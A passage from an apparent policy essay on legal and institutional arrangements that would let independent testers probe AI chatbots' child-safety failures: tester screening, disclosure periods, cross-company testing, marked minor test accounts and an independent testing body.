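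Companies have legitimate reasons to screen testers, including security and the cost of supervising them. The 2024 proposal suggests that they could let universities or nonprofits choose the testers. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But the proposal acknowledges that this method fails if a company accepts only a few partners or shuts out the most critical ones.

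Confidentiality periods create a similar problem. CCDH showed OpenAI *Fake Friend* one day before publication, far less than the customary 90 days. A strict 90-day rule might have denied CCDH protection or kept parents from learning about the failures for three months. Security researchers wait so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. But children who get bad advice from a chatbot after asking plain questions are already at risk, so a shorter period would make more sense. The 2024 proposal allows for one because the two sides agree on the period.

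### Agreed testing between companies

Meta could have asked its rivals for permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how a testing contract can include a safe harbor. The contract would list what evaluators may do and when the protection ends, so that they don't narrow their tests or soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. However, such agreements take more time and money to negotiate.

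A rival could also refuse, or use the negotiations to keep embarrassing subjects off the list. Two companies that test each other have a reason to be lenient, since each can retaliate. Publishing the prompts and all the results would make leniency easier to spot, and a company that refused a reasonable request would at least have to explain why. Meta would have a much stronger defence if it could show that OpenAI or Google had refused such a request.

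### Test accounts marked as minors

A company could also supply accounts that work exactly like a 13-year-old's but carry a hidden mark showing that an adult tester controls them. Testers would see the restricted version of the chatbot without making up a child's identity. The company could leave their conversations out of its statistics and training data, and its staff would know not to call the police.

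To stop the company from treating marked accounts differently, an outside organisation could hold the list of accounts and reveal a tester's identity only when a reviewer was about to contact a parent or the authorities. This would still use some of the reviewer's time, but it would test the whole alert system. The organisation could also open a few unmarked accounts and compare the answers they received with those given to marked accounts. If the marked accounts received much better answers, that would suggest the company was treating them differently.

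Accounts that a company supplies to testers can't show whether it notices a child who has registered as an adult. Testing this requires an account with an adult's birth date and messages that sound like a child's, so the tester has to pretend to some extent whatever the company provides.

### An independent testing body

A single organisation could put the same prompts to every major chatbot, including Meta AI, and publish the results. Meta would get the comparison it says it wanted, and so would parents and smaller companies that can't afford hundreds of contractors. The organisation could employ clinicians to judge the replies and could limit how much disturbing material each tester handles.

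*Frontier AI Auditing* discusses an AI version of the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The board would set standards for testers rather than test chatbots itself. A safe harbor could refer to those standards, which would give courts and companies a firmer test than "good faith."

A single testing body would have blind spots, however, and companies could learn to pass its tests. If companies funded it, it might test them less strictly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that thousands of people are willing to test AI systems, far more than any company employs and from a much wider range of backgrounds. The central body could run the regular comparisons while a safe harbor protected everyone else who looked for problems it had missed.

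These arrangements would take time to set up, but companies can act without waiting for a new institution or law. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that they can publish permission to test, open a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate. For child safety, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI could begin by stating that testers who register an account as an invented teenager, follow the rules and report the results will not lose the account.
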